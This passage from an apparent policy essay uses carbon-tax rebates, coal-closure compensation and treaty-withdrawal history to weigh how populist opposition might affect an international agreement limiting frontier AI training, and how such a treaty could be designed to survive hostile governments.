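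Arms control also has a weaker record than its best-known treaties suggest. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states go ahead alone on autonomous weapons, as 111 states did when they signed a ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of that ban, but a frontier AI treaty could not succeed without them.

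The Montreal Protocol is the closest match to AI in industry structure. A few companies made most CFCs, as a few make advanced chips, and treaty members could restrict trade in either product. But CFC makers such as DuPont could sell other gases when governments banned CFCs, whereas a frontier developer has nothing as valuable to sell in place of frontier models. The Protocol is therefore a better guide to enforcing an AI agreement than to winning the industry's support for one.

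Others would stop looking for a single model. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* recommends narrow agreements on particular problems, such as AI in armed conflict. Amir proposes a rule that a human must authorise lethal force and a crisis line between major powers, because he thinks each side would benefit from them whatever the other did. If he is right, they should be easy to agree on but would change little, since states would have reason to adopt them anyway. A commander who expected to lose a battle by waiting for a human might not agree that requiring human authorisation benefits everyone.

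### Which climate lessons hold

| Feature | Climate | Frontier AI | What happens to the climate lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that must agree | Many large emitters | The United States and China, with help from chip suppliers | Reverses: broad membership matters less and each exit matters more |
| Who pays first | Households, through fuel and power prices | Companies and investors | Reverses at first, but may return once people depend on AI |
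| Who loses work | Fossil fuel workers, if governments act | Many kinds of worker if they don't, and builders if they do | Undetermined |
| Visibility of harm | Grows over decades | Scattered incidents, perhaps little warning of the worst | Undetermined |
| Checking compliance | Outsiders can measure gases in the air | Inspectors can count chips but not easily see their use | Transfers: independent evidence is better than self-reporting |
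| Military value | Low | High | Reverses: rivals will want the inspections that Paris did without |
| Speed | Decades of talks, decades of damage | Large changes within months | Transfers: draft early and make limits easy to revise |
| Undoing a lapse | Later cuts make up for much of it | Very hard once weights or methods spread | Reverses: rejoining repairs much less |

The climate record is most reliable as a guide to how domestic politics affects whether treaties are approved. An AI treaty would face the same Senate that kept the United States out of Kyoto, and its supporters would need allies in industry like those who helped to pass the Kigali Amendment. The record is least reliable on the form an agreement should take. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which requires little of its members, but an agreement on frontier AI would need a few countries to accept demanding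 commitments. It is also unclear from climate experience whether populism would threaten an AI treaty more than it has threatened climate treaties. Anger at AI companies could make it easier for governments to join, but a single populist victory in a US election could do damage that the next government could not repair.

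## Whether compensation and a public say reduce populist opposition

People who hold the fourth view think governments often provoke populist revolts by adopting policies that benefit one group and harm another without consulting either. They think the harmed group's demands for a share of the gains and a say in the decision are often reasonable, and they expect policies that meet those demands to last longer. Governments have tested sharing the gains several times in climate policy, but there is less evidence about giving people a say.

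### How a carbon dividend works

A carbon dividend pays the revenue from a carbon price back to households, usually in equal shares. If a government charges €50 a tonne and the average household emits 5 tonnes a year, every household receives €250. A household that emits 4 tonnes pays €200 and gains a net €50, while one that emits 10 tonnes pays €500 and loses a net €250.

Most households can gain because a few heavy emitters raise the average. If five households emit 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10 tonnes, the average is 5, and four of the five receive more than they pay. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on fuel than richer ones but less money in total, so equal payments usually favour them. Everyone still saves €50 for each tonne they avoid emitting, so the dividend preserves the incentive to cut emissions.

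Some poorer people still lose money, even with a dividend. Two nurses may earn the same salary, but one takes the tram to work while the other drives from a village and heats her house with oil. Douenne, an economist who has studied the French case, warns that such differences between households with similar incomes raise doubts about whether a dividend is fair and politically viable.

### The yellow vests

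France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 a tonne. By 2018 it had reached €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. Households received no carbon dividend. The government had also just replaced the wealth tax with a narrower tax on property, so critics could say it was taxing commuters to fund a tax cut for the rich.

In November 2018, protesters in the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry began blocking roads across the country. Many were workers from rural and semi-urban areas who depended on their cars. The government soon abandoned the planned fuel tax increases.

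Most yellow vest protesters do not seem to have opposed climate policy itself. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, cite a survey in which activists in the movement worried about the environment and supported green measures but wanted them to be fairer. Many also wanted a say in policy and demanded the right to call referendums.

A dividend that seems to answer the complaint about fairness may still fail to win support. In February and March 2019, while the protests were still going on, Douenne and Fabre surveyed more than 3,000 French people about a carbon tax of €50 a tonne, which would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol and fund a payment of €110 a year to each adult. They estimated that 70 per cent of households would gain, but only 14 per cent of respondents thought theirs would, and only 10 per cent approved of the plan.

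The respondents were also pessimistic about the tax's other effects. Only 20 per cent thought it would benefit poorer households, and 17 per cent thought it would do much for the environment. New information did little to reduce this pessimism, because people tended to accept bad news about the tax and dismiss good news. Those who already opposed the tax or felt close to the yellow vests were especially likely to do this. Both distrust and motivated reasoning could explain the pattern, according to *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022). Pevehouse expected populists to treat information from international institutions similarly.

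People who did believe they would gain were far more supportive. To measure the effect of that belief, Douenne and Fabre offered versions of the plan that paid only the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. Chance could decide whether someone a little over a third of the way up the income scale saw a version that included them or one that just left them out. Suppose that being included convinces an extra 14 people in every 100 that they would gain, and that an extra 7 accept the tax. Being convinced then raises acceptance by 7 out of 14, or 50 percentage points, which is about what Douenne and Fabre found.

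A dividend could win a lot of support if people believed in it, but telling them the figures convinced few. The survey's timing probably made the result look worse than it would in a calmer year, since about half of French people accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax both before and after the protests.

### Rebates in Switzerland and Canada

The French survey was about a hypothetical dividend, and people might trust a real one after receiving it for a few years. In a 2022 study, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*, Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues tested this in the only two countries that then had national rebate schemes.

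Switzerland had been paying residents a carbon tax rebate for more than a decade, as a discount on health insurance worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. In a survey of 1,050 residents that year, 85 per cent did not know they received it. The researchers asked half the respondents to find their insurance forms and showed them where the discount appeared. This modestly raised support for the existing tax but not for a higher one. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the tax and the rebate.

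Canada's federal government began taxing carbon in 2019 in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and about 80 per cent of households there received more in rebates than they paid in tax. Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Support for carbon pricing barely changed in Ontario and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, to 32 per cent. Shortly after the first rebates, only 55 per cent of respondents in Ontario knew they had received one. In Saskatchewan, the average guess of the rebate's size was C$268, when the true average was C$444.

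The researchers then showed some respondents a mock tax return listing their household's rebate. Their support for the tax did not change, but they became more likely to think that the rebate did not cover their costs, an effect concentrated among Conservative voters. They may have found the rebate small compared with what they thought they were paying. Support depended far more on party loyalty than on the rebate. At the end of the study, 75 per cent of Liberal voters in Ontario supported carbon pricing, compared with 32 per cent of Conservative voters.

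Both countries had paid their rebates in ways that were easy to miss, so more visible payments might still have reduced opposition. Canada switched to separate quarterly payments in July 2022, but this did not save the tax. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned for years on the slogan "axe the tax", and in 2023 the Liberal government weakened its own case by exempting heating oil for three years. It was hard to explain why some families needed an exemption if the rebate already left most of them better off.

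Mark Carney, a Liberal, made ending the consumer carbon charge one of his first acts as prime minister in March 2025. The charge had reached C$80 a tonne, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol, according to Western Wheel. A driver therefore paid C$8.80 in carbon tax each time they filled a 50-litre tank, while the rebate arrived four times a year. The charge ended on 1 April 2025 under new regulations, and the government also wound down the rebate, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

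Harrison, Lepissier and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Divisive Politics Doomed Canada's Carbon Tax* that Conservative voters overestimated what the tax added to petrol prices and underestimated their rebates. Voters may also have disliked the tax for other reasons, since inflation was high for part of this period and any fuel tax was easy to attack. The rebate may have helped the policy survive the 2019 and 2021 elections, but no one can know how those elections would have gone without it.

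Carney ended Canada's consumer carbon tax but kept the separate carbon price for industry. EY's *Canada is eliminating consumer carbon tax* (2025) describes the change as part of an effort to refocus carbon pricing on industry. Companies pass some of the industrial price on to their customers, but it does not appear on a petrol receipt. Limits on AI training would also fall on companies first, so the industrial price may be a closer comparison than the consumer tax.

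### Spanish coal towns and Milan's drivers

Compensation looks more effective in two studies of people who stood to lose a lot. In October 2018, Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) examines how mining towns voted six months after the agreement.

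About 1,700 miners and subcontractors were due to lose their jobs. Those over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and retraining. The government also promised money for new businesses and environmental restoration in the towns, as part of a package worth €250 million through 2027.

Bolet and colleagues compared the change in the Socialists' share of the vote in 108 mining municipalities with the change in 416 others in the same three provinces. They estimated that the agreement won the party an extra 1.8 percentage points in the mining towns, a small gain made just after the party had announced the closure of the main local industry. An earlier study found that the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish towns where companies had moved jobs abroad.

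The payments to miners do not seem to explain the result, because the Socialists did not gain more in towns with more miners. They gained more in Asturias, where mining unions were stronger than in the other two provinces. The unions had negotiated the agreement and held local meetings to explain it, and Bolet and colleagues think the unions' support for it spread to the wider community. But Asturias differs from the other provinces in many ways, so they treat this evidence as suggestive. Most of the money had also not been paid by the time of the vote, so voters were responding to the promise of it.

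In July 2018, Milan's city government announced a ban on older, more polluting cars across most of the city during weekday working hours. Owners of banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750. Lega, a right-wing populist party, attacked the plan as the work of a "radical-chic left" that only claimed to be the people's friend.

Colantone and colleagues compared owners of banned diesel cars with owners of petrol cars of the same generation, which were not banned, and with owners of slightly newer cars. The ban made affected owners 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega in the 2019 European election, but it did not turn them against environmental policy. They were as worried about pollution as other drivers, and more likely to say that governments and big companies should be responsible for dealing with it.

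Owners who received money from the city to replace their cars were no more likely to switch to Lega than drivers unaffected by the ban. This result fits the fourth view, but Colantone and colleagues warn against taking it as proof that the money worked. Owners had to apply, and those who did may already have been better informed or less hostile to the city government. The survey also did not establish whether these owners had been paid before they voted.

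### Why some payments worked better than others

| Policy | Who paid | What they received | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| French carbon tax | Anyone who bought fuel | No dividend | The government abandoned planned increases in 2018 |
| Swiss carbon tax | Users of heating fuels | A small discount on health insurance | Few people noticed, and voters rejected an increase in 2021 |
| Canadian consumer carbon price | Households in most provinces | A rebate larger than the tax for about 80 per cent | The government ended both in 2025 |
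| Spanish coal closures | About 1,700 workers and their towns | Pensions, redundancy pay and local investment | The governing party gained 1.8 points in mining towns |
| Milan's car ban | Owners of older cars | Money towards a new car, for some who applied | Owners turned to Lega unless they had received the money |

For a dividend to work, most people in a country have to believe that it leaves them better off, and the gain is usually small. The household in the first example gains €50 a year, but to know that, it would have to work out its emissions, the effect of the tax on everything it buys and the size of its payment. Most people won't do this, so they rely on politicians they already trust. A miner offered redundancy pay, or a driver offered money for a new car, can see what the payment is for and what it is worth.

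Canada and Spain also differed in who explained the policy to the people affected. Canadians heard about the rebate mainly from the party that had imposed the tax, while the largest rival party told them they were being cheated. Spanish miners heard about their agreement from their own unions. The main Spanish opposition party abstained when parliament voted on the measures, so nobody organised a national campaign against the measures.

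Spain's government also had an unusual advantage because European Union rules already required uncompetitive mines that had received state aid to close by the end of 2018. The alternative to the agreement was therefore probably closure with less help. A government that chooses to shut a profitable industry cannot make that argument, and an AI company during an investment boom is much more like a profitable industry than an uncompetitive coal mine.

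Success also meant different things in these cases. The Spanish agreement had to keep its support in a few small towns for six months, until one election, while Canada's rebate had to hold up for six years against a national campaign. If a Spanish party had attacked the coal agreement for six years, support for the agreement might have faded too.

Even so, compensation seems to work best when the losses are large and fall on people the government can identify, and when someone those people trust vouches for the offer. It can also be expensive. Spain's package came to about €149,000 per worker due to lose a job, although much of the money was for the towns. At the same rate, a package for the 2.8 million Americans who worked in fossil fuels in 2019 would cost more than €400 billion.

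### Leaders who find redistribution costly

Compensation also depends on having a leader who is willing and able to pay it. Melnick (2024), in *Domestic Inequality, Heterogeneous Redistribution, and Exit from International Agreements*, built a mathematical model of trade agreements in which leaders differ in this respect. In the model, an agreement makes a country richer, but most of the gains go to one group. Leaving the agreement makes the country poorer and more equal.

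Two candidates compete for office. Each proposes to stay or leave and promises to move some income from the winners to the losers. Moving income is costly for both candidates but more so for one. Melnick suggests the difference might come from ideology, incompetence or resistance from officials.

Suppose there are as many winners as losers, and the economy is worth 110 inside the agreement and 100 outside it. Without transfers, the winners get 80 per cent of income inside the agreement and 60 per cent outside it.

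| Proposal | Winners' income | Losers' income |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, with no transfer | 88 | 22 |
| Stay, and move 5 per cent of national income to the losers | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Stay, and move 20 per cent | 66 | 44 |
| Leave, with no transfer | 60 | 40 |

A candidate who can move 20 per cent should stay, because both groups then do better than they would outside. One who can move only 5 per cent does better by leaving, which is their least costly way to promise equality. Leaving raises losers' incomes from 27.5 to 40. In the model, the candidate gains more votes from this than they lose from the winners' losses, because extra income matters more to people who have less.

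Melnick shows that leaders who find redistribution costly always offer less of it and leave agreements more readily than other leaders. Both kinds of leader are more tempted to leave as inequality rises, but none would leave if redistribution cost nothing. He thinks this helps explain why American Republicans, who dislike redistribution but once favoured trade agreements, turned against those agreements as inequality grew.

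Neither candidate in the model has to be a populist, since a politician who has never attacked an elite could still leave an agreement to win over the people it has hurt. Melnick supports the model with patterns in past withdrawals, such as the large share that involved economic organisations, but does not test whether leaders who redistribute less leave more often. He also cites a 2021 study by Helen Milner in which welfare programmes did not seem to reduce the votes that far-right parties gained from exposure to trade. If that is right, compensation may come too late, or may not address what these voters are angry about.

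An agreement limiting AI could reverse Melnick's result. Suppose that staying in the agreement keeps the economy at 100, with 60 going to the winners and 40 to the losers. Leaving lets AI companies expand the economy to 110, but most of the gains go to them and their investors, and the losers get only 22 before any redistribution. A leader who could redistribute 20 per cent of income might now leave, because she could make both groups better off by giving the winners 66 and the losers 44. A leader who could redistribute only 5 per cent could raise the losers' income to just 27.5, so they would want to stay. Sharing AI's gains widely could therefore weaken support for limiting AI, unless voters also counted the dangers that the limits prevented.

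### Giving the public a say

After the yellow vest protests, President Emmanuel Macron created a Citizens' Convention on Climate. Its 150 members, selected by lottery, met between October 2019 and June 2020 to find socially fair ways of cutting French emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. They heard from experts, debated and made 149 proposals, none of which was to revive the carbon tax increase.

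Macron had promised to send the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or into regulations. He rejected three of them immediately, including a tax on company dividends, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes that took less than four hours by train, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

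Macron and the French parliament could argue that they were elected and the convention was not. But Macron had promised to act on the convention's proposals without a filter, so any change looked like a betrayal. A government that asks people for their views and then overrules them may give populists more to attack than one that never asks. Ireland avoided this problem with abortion by letting all voters, not only the members of its citizens' assembly, make the final decision. After the assembly recommended changing the constitution, the government held a referendum in 2018, and 66 per cent voted to remove the ban.

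#### A global assembly on AI

Landemore, a political theorist who served on the governance committee of a later French convention, has called for global and democratic ways of governing AI (Landemore 2023). *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) sets out her plan, which has three stages because she thinks there may not be time for the best method.

AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do. The models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. People would then debate and revise the draft online, with AI systems facilitating. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that the United Nations could convene.

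The result would not bind states as a treaty does. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have invoked for decades. She also wants countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. Those penalties would need the cooperation of the governments and companies that control the chips, and some of those governments might themselves refuse to take part.

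A populist could object that the plan begins by asking the heads of AI companies to run a consultation about their own industry. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that AI models do not summarise opinion neutrally. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with a survey covering 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She replies that the later, slower stages would correct the first. But if time ran out after the first stage, as she fears it might, the companies' draft would be the only one.

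Weinberg (2026) is also cautious in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, arguing that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation. The assemblies held on AI so far have been small. In one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, 40 people produced 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

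A global assembly would also give each country very little weight. If 1,000 members were drawn by lot from the whole world, each would represent about eight million people, and a country with Norway's population would have about an even chance of having no member. Sovereigntists would see little difference between such an assembly and government by foreign officials. National assemblies or referendums would answer their objection better, because the people deciding would be fellow citizens.

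#### International bodies that claim to serve the people

International organisations might also reduce opposition by changing how they describe themselves. Carnegie, Clark and Fan studied organisations' Twitter messages and ran survey experiments that varied how an organisation was presented. They found that an organisation can sometimes improve its image among populists by presenting itself as an agent of the people.

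This counts against the view that populists will reject any international body, whatever it does. But it is only weak evidence that better messages could save a treaty, because a voter may rate an organisation more favourably in a survey and still vote for a politician who wants to leave it. The message would also need to be roughly true. An AI inspectorate that claimed to protect ordinary people from powerful companies would soon lose credibility if most of its inspectors came from those companies and later returned to them.

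### Sharing the gains from AI

Several proposals would apply the same ideas to AI, and the simplest is a dividend. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5 per cent of their value each year and dividing the proceeds among all American adults. He estimated that within a decade each adult might receive about $13,500 a year.

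A payment of that size would be much harder to overlook than a Swiss insurance discount, and recipients would not see a matching charge whenever they bought petrol. It would also give them an interest in the companies' growth, so an adult who received $13,500 because AI companies were valuable might hesitate to support a treaty that made them less so. A dividend like this could soften anger at AI companies, but that anger is one of the few political forces that might win support for an agreement to limit them.

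A cap on AI training also raises no money by itself, whereas a carbon tax funds its own dividend. A government that wanted to compensate people for a treaty's effects would have to find the money elsewhere, possibly from an industry whose growth it had just restricted.

Other proposals deal with the local costs of data centres. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a rule under which large new data centres in one power company's area must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less. This makes other customers less likely to pay for power lines that the data centres turn out not to need.

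*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues that residents near data centres are often consulted but rarely feel heard. It recommends community benefit agreements, in which a developer makes enforceable promises on matters such as local jobs and environmental protection. These resemble the Spanish coal agreement more than a dividend does, because local people negotiate the terms and can see whether the company keeps them. But IHRB notes that such agreements depend on a community's bargaining power, and a poor county that badly wants the investment may not have much.

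Such arrangements meet reasonable demands, but residents who are satisfied with them may lose interest in an international agreement. Compensation would help a treaty more directly if it went to those the treaty would hurt, such as the electricians who build data centres and the towns that rely on the centres for tax revenue.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI, with or without a treaty, are a much larger group. At the Spanish rate, helping ten million of them would cost about €1.5 trillion. Some proposals would copy Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme begun in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Its history shows the risk of relying on such promises. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in 2022, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers, while the trade agreements it was meant to make acceptable stayed in force.

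## Whether a treaty can be written to survive a hostile government

Suppose a treaty on frontier AI needs both the United States and China, and in each four-year term each country has a one-in-four chance of getting a government that leaves. Over three terms, there are six occasions on which a country could leave, so the treaty's chance of lasting is 0.75 to the sixth power, or about 18 per cent. If the chance of leaving is instead one in ten, the treaty has a 53 per cent chance of lasting the twelve years.

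These odds are invented, and multiplying them assumes that each outcome is independent. But the same party often wins twice running, and a recession can bring hostile governments to power in several countries at once. Because hostile terms tend to coincide, as do friendly ones, the treaty is more likely to survive than multiplication suggests. China has no competitive national elections, so the danger there is that its leaders change their minds, which need not happen on a four-year cycle.

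| Chance of lasting three terms | One-in-four risk per term | One-in-ten risk per term |
|---|---|---|
| Two indispensable states, independent risks | 18% | 53% |
| Two indispensable states that always turn hostile together | 42% | 73% |
| Five indispensable states, independent risks | 1% | 21% |

States rarely leave multilateral treaties. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010 and only 572 cases in which one state left while others stayed. That is about one exit for every 130 ratifications, though many of these treaties demanded little. The United States, by contrast, has changed its position on the Paris Agreement every time the White House has changed party since 2016. Democratic presidents have also withdrawn from international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*,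 list seven American exits from formal organisations under Democratic presidents between 1945 and 2022, and six under Republicans.

Negotiators can try to write a treaty that a hostile government is less likely to leave. If its provisions deterred half of the hostile governments in the first example, the risk of withdrawal per term would fall from one in four to one in eight, and the treaty's chance of survival would rise from 18 to 45 per cent.

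### Treaty, executive agreement or domestic law

An American president can often choose between a treaty approved by the Senate and an executive agreement. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long 7,966 American agreements stayed in force, using official lists from 1982 to 2012. Those the Senate approved lasted significantly longer, even after he allowed for other differences between the agreements. He thinks this is because persuading two-thirds of the Senate takes political effort, which shows other countries that the president's promise is serious.

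Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko counted an agreement as failed when it dropped off the list, although many agreements are meant to expire. The United States made four food agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities each time, so the cooperation outlasted each agreement. In her sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. An agreement that can win 67 votes in the Senate already has support in both parties, so it might last longer whatever its legal form.

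Congress could also write a treaty's limits into an ordinary law. A president who left the treaty would still have to enforce the law until Congress repealed it. The 2020 law on HFCs works this way, so leaving the Kigali Amendment would not by itself end the American phase-down. A domestic law should also trouble sovereigntists less, because national legislators can change it. But a hostile president can enforce a law weakly or cut the responsible agency's budget, and China would have no legal claim if Congress repealed the law.

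Some countries make leaving harder through domestic law. Argentina needs the approval of its congress to leave the Paris Agreement, according to AAPG Explorer, which may be another reason Javier Milei has stayed in. The US Congress has passed a similar law only for NATO, and no court has tested it. Still, such a rule has an advantage over a foreign penalty, because the country's own legislature can block the president.

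### Soft agreements that opponents still attacked

Negotiators sometimes choose a non-binding text in the hope that opponents will find nothing to attack. The UN's Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration, which governments adopted in December 2018, shows how this can fail. The text states that it is not legally binding and affirms each state's right to set its own migration policy. Donald Trump's administration had nonetheless abandoned the talks a year before its adoption, and Hungary and Austria pulled out during 2018. In Belgium, the Flemish nationalist party N-VA left the governing coalition because the prime minister supported the compact, and he resigned within days.

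The compact's non-binding form did not reassure opponents, who argued that courts and campaigners would gradually turn its promises into obligations. A non-binding text can even help their case, because governments can usually endorse one without a vote in parliament, and critics can then say that officials made a deal without asking anybody. The UN General Assembly still endorsed the compact by 152 votes to 5. Leaving it was also easy to reverse. Jair Bolsonaro took Brazil out in January 2019, and his successor brought it back four years later.

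Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025 that WHO calls legally binding. Negotiators tried to protect it by keeping its terms weak, and the text states that WHO has no authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. Opponents had long claimed that the agreement would grant those powers, and the disclaimer did not end their campaign. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged Joe Biden not to support the agreement and insisted that any such text would need Senate approval. Trump ended American participation in the negotiations on his first day back in office. Slovakia, under the populist prime minister Robert Fico, then demanded a vote instead of the usual consensus, though no country voted against the agreement.

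Populists are not the main cause of the Pandemic Agreement's present difficulties. Governments cannot begin to ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. They now hope to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes unresolved questions about which pathogens the annex should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Governments that are not hostile to WHO could easily disagree about all of these.

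Negotiators who choose a soft form for an AI agreement would therefore give up verification and penalties in return for political protection they might not get. An exit would at least do less damage, since there would be less to lose.

### Notice periods that cross an election

A notice period gives other members time to bargain and voters time to intervene. When the United States gave notice in October 2018 that it would leave the postal union, members used the following year to agree on reforms that kept it in. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, points out that Trump gave notice of leaving WHO in 2020 and Biden cancelled it before the one-year notice period ended. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, at the start of a term, so no presidential election fell within the notice period, and the United States left a year later.

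The Paris Agreement's timetable put the first American exit on the day after the 2020 election. Time observed when Trump gave notice that this made the exit more politically fraught. A treaty could ensure that a presidential election always fell between notice and exit by requiring slightly more than four years' notice. A hostile American government would then have to win two elections in a row to leave.

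If this rule applied to both countries in the opening example, and a friendly government always cancelled its predecessor's notice, the chance of the treaty surviving three terms would rise from 18 to 79 per cent. No other clause could easily raise it as much, but the estimate generously assumes that a hostile government would keep obeying the treaty while it waited to leave. It might instead stop enforcing the limits on the day it gave notice, and four years of open violation would be no better than an exit.

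A four-year notice period would also be hard to defend to voters, because a president elected on a promise to leave could not keep it before the next election. The one-year period in the superintelligence treaty is easier to justify, but if a president gave notice on taking office, the country would be out of the treaty with three years of the term left.

### Penalties and the climate club

A club is a group of states that gives members benefits or penalizes outsiders to make joining worthwhile. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed one whose members would all set a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. The tariff would apply to every product, whatever its emissions, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

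In one of his examples, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, all the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are annual, in 2011 dollars.

| Tariff on outsiders | Net benefit if the United States joins | Net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4 per cent | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

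Without a tariff on non-members, the United States does better by free riding on other countries' cuts. With one, it loses $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gains $36.7 billion by joining, because it can then tax imports from the remaining outsiders. Nordhaus simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and no country joined without a tariff. A treaty that demands more needs a larger penalty. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains, but at $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every country in.

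The model describes a calculating government better than a hostile one. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he deliberately leaves out partisan and ideological behaviour. Of the $44.1 billion the United States would gain by joining, $36.7 billion comes from taxing other countries' goods, which a president who likes tariffs can do without joining. If the United States could collect that money either way, its gain from joining would fall to $7.4 billion.

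Members of an AI treaty could withhold advanced chips, as well as access to their markets, from countries outside it. Trade measures worked for the Montreal Protocol, and Argentina's trade with Europe gave Milei a reason to stay in the Paris Agreement. But members have to be able to hurt the country that might leave. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips and relies on the United States for its defence, so a threat to cut off American companies would be hard to believe. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, which leaves less to threaten China with. Offering to relax those restrictions might do more to bring China in, but it would leave China with more computing power if the treaty later failed.

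### Fixed terms and escape clauses

Negotiators can also set an end date for a treaty and plan to renegotiate it. Koremenos argues that this often makes a commitment more reliable, because governments are more willing to keep a bargain they know they can revise. This approach should help most when nobody can predict who will gain from the treaty, as is the case with AI.

Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their production to grow. A fixed term let both sides accept the first quotas, and later agreements changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983. She also thinks the United States, which disliked cartels but feared instability in Latin America, would probably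 not have joined an agreement without an end date.

A fixed term answers part of the sovereigntist complaint, since voters in 2045 would not be bound by a 2027 promise that nobody had renewed. It could also let China ask for a higher limit as its industry caught up. The danger is that a hostile government can wait for the treaty to expire, as New START did in February 2026, instead of withdrawing. If renewal needs the Senate's approval, 34 senators can end the treaty without any president having to take the blame. Automatic renewal unless a member objects would be safer, though a government that objected would in effect be using an exit clause.

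An escape clause lets a state suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. Trade agreements, for example, commonly allow a government to raise tariffs temporarily when a surge of imports threatens an industry. This gives a government under pressure at home a less drastic option than withdrawal. A frontier AI treaty could safely use such a clause to allow late reporting or to give a medical project extra computing power under inspection. Suspending the limit on training itself would be unsafe, because even a short lapse might be impossible to undo.

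### Obligations that lapse if others cheat

A treaty could release each member from its limits if another member broke them. This would answer the objection that American companies would obey the treaty while Chinese ones cheated. It would also discourage cheating, since a state caught secretly exceeding the limits would free its rival to exceed them too.

Voters may not insist on such a clause. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in each of China and the United States for *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*. They found that respondents in both countries cared what other countries contributed, but concluded that public support would probably survive other countries' failures to cut emissions. People might be less forgiving about AI, where a rival's cheating could threaten their security.

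The clause would also give a hostile government a respectable excuse to leave. In 2019 the United States left a treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles after accusing Russia of violating it. Its NATO allies agreed with the accusation. But a government that wanted to leave an AI treaty could make a similar charge on much weaker evidence, and data centres are harder to judge from outside than missiles. Requiring a finding by an independent body would prevent this, but foreigners would then decide whether a country was free to protect itself. A milder version would let a state match a specific violation, for example by training one model of the same size, while its other obligations continued.

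### Who inspects and who joins first

Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested several of these design choices on voters in 2012. They showed 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany pairs of imaginary climate agreements and asked which they preferred. They varied the cost, membership, monitoring and penalties at random to separate the effect of each. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012) found that cost had the largest effect, and that raising the cost to households from 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income reduced support by 10 percentage points.

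Respondents generally preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves. However, people who were lukewarm about climate cooperation became less supportive if the United Nations or Greenpeace did the monitoring. A hostile politician would try to win over these voters, so a UN inspectorate for AI might lose support among the people a treaty most needed.

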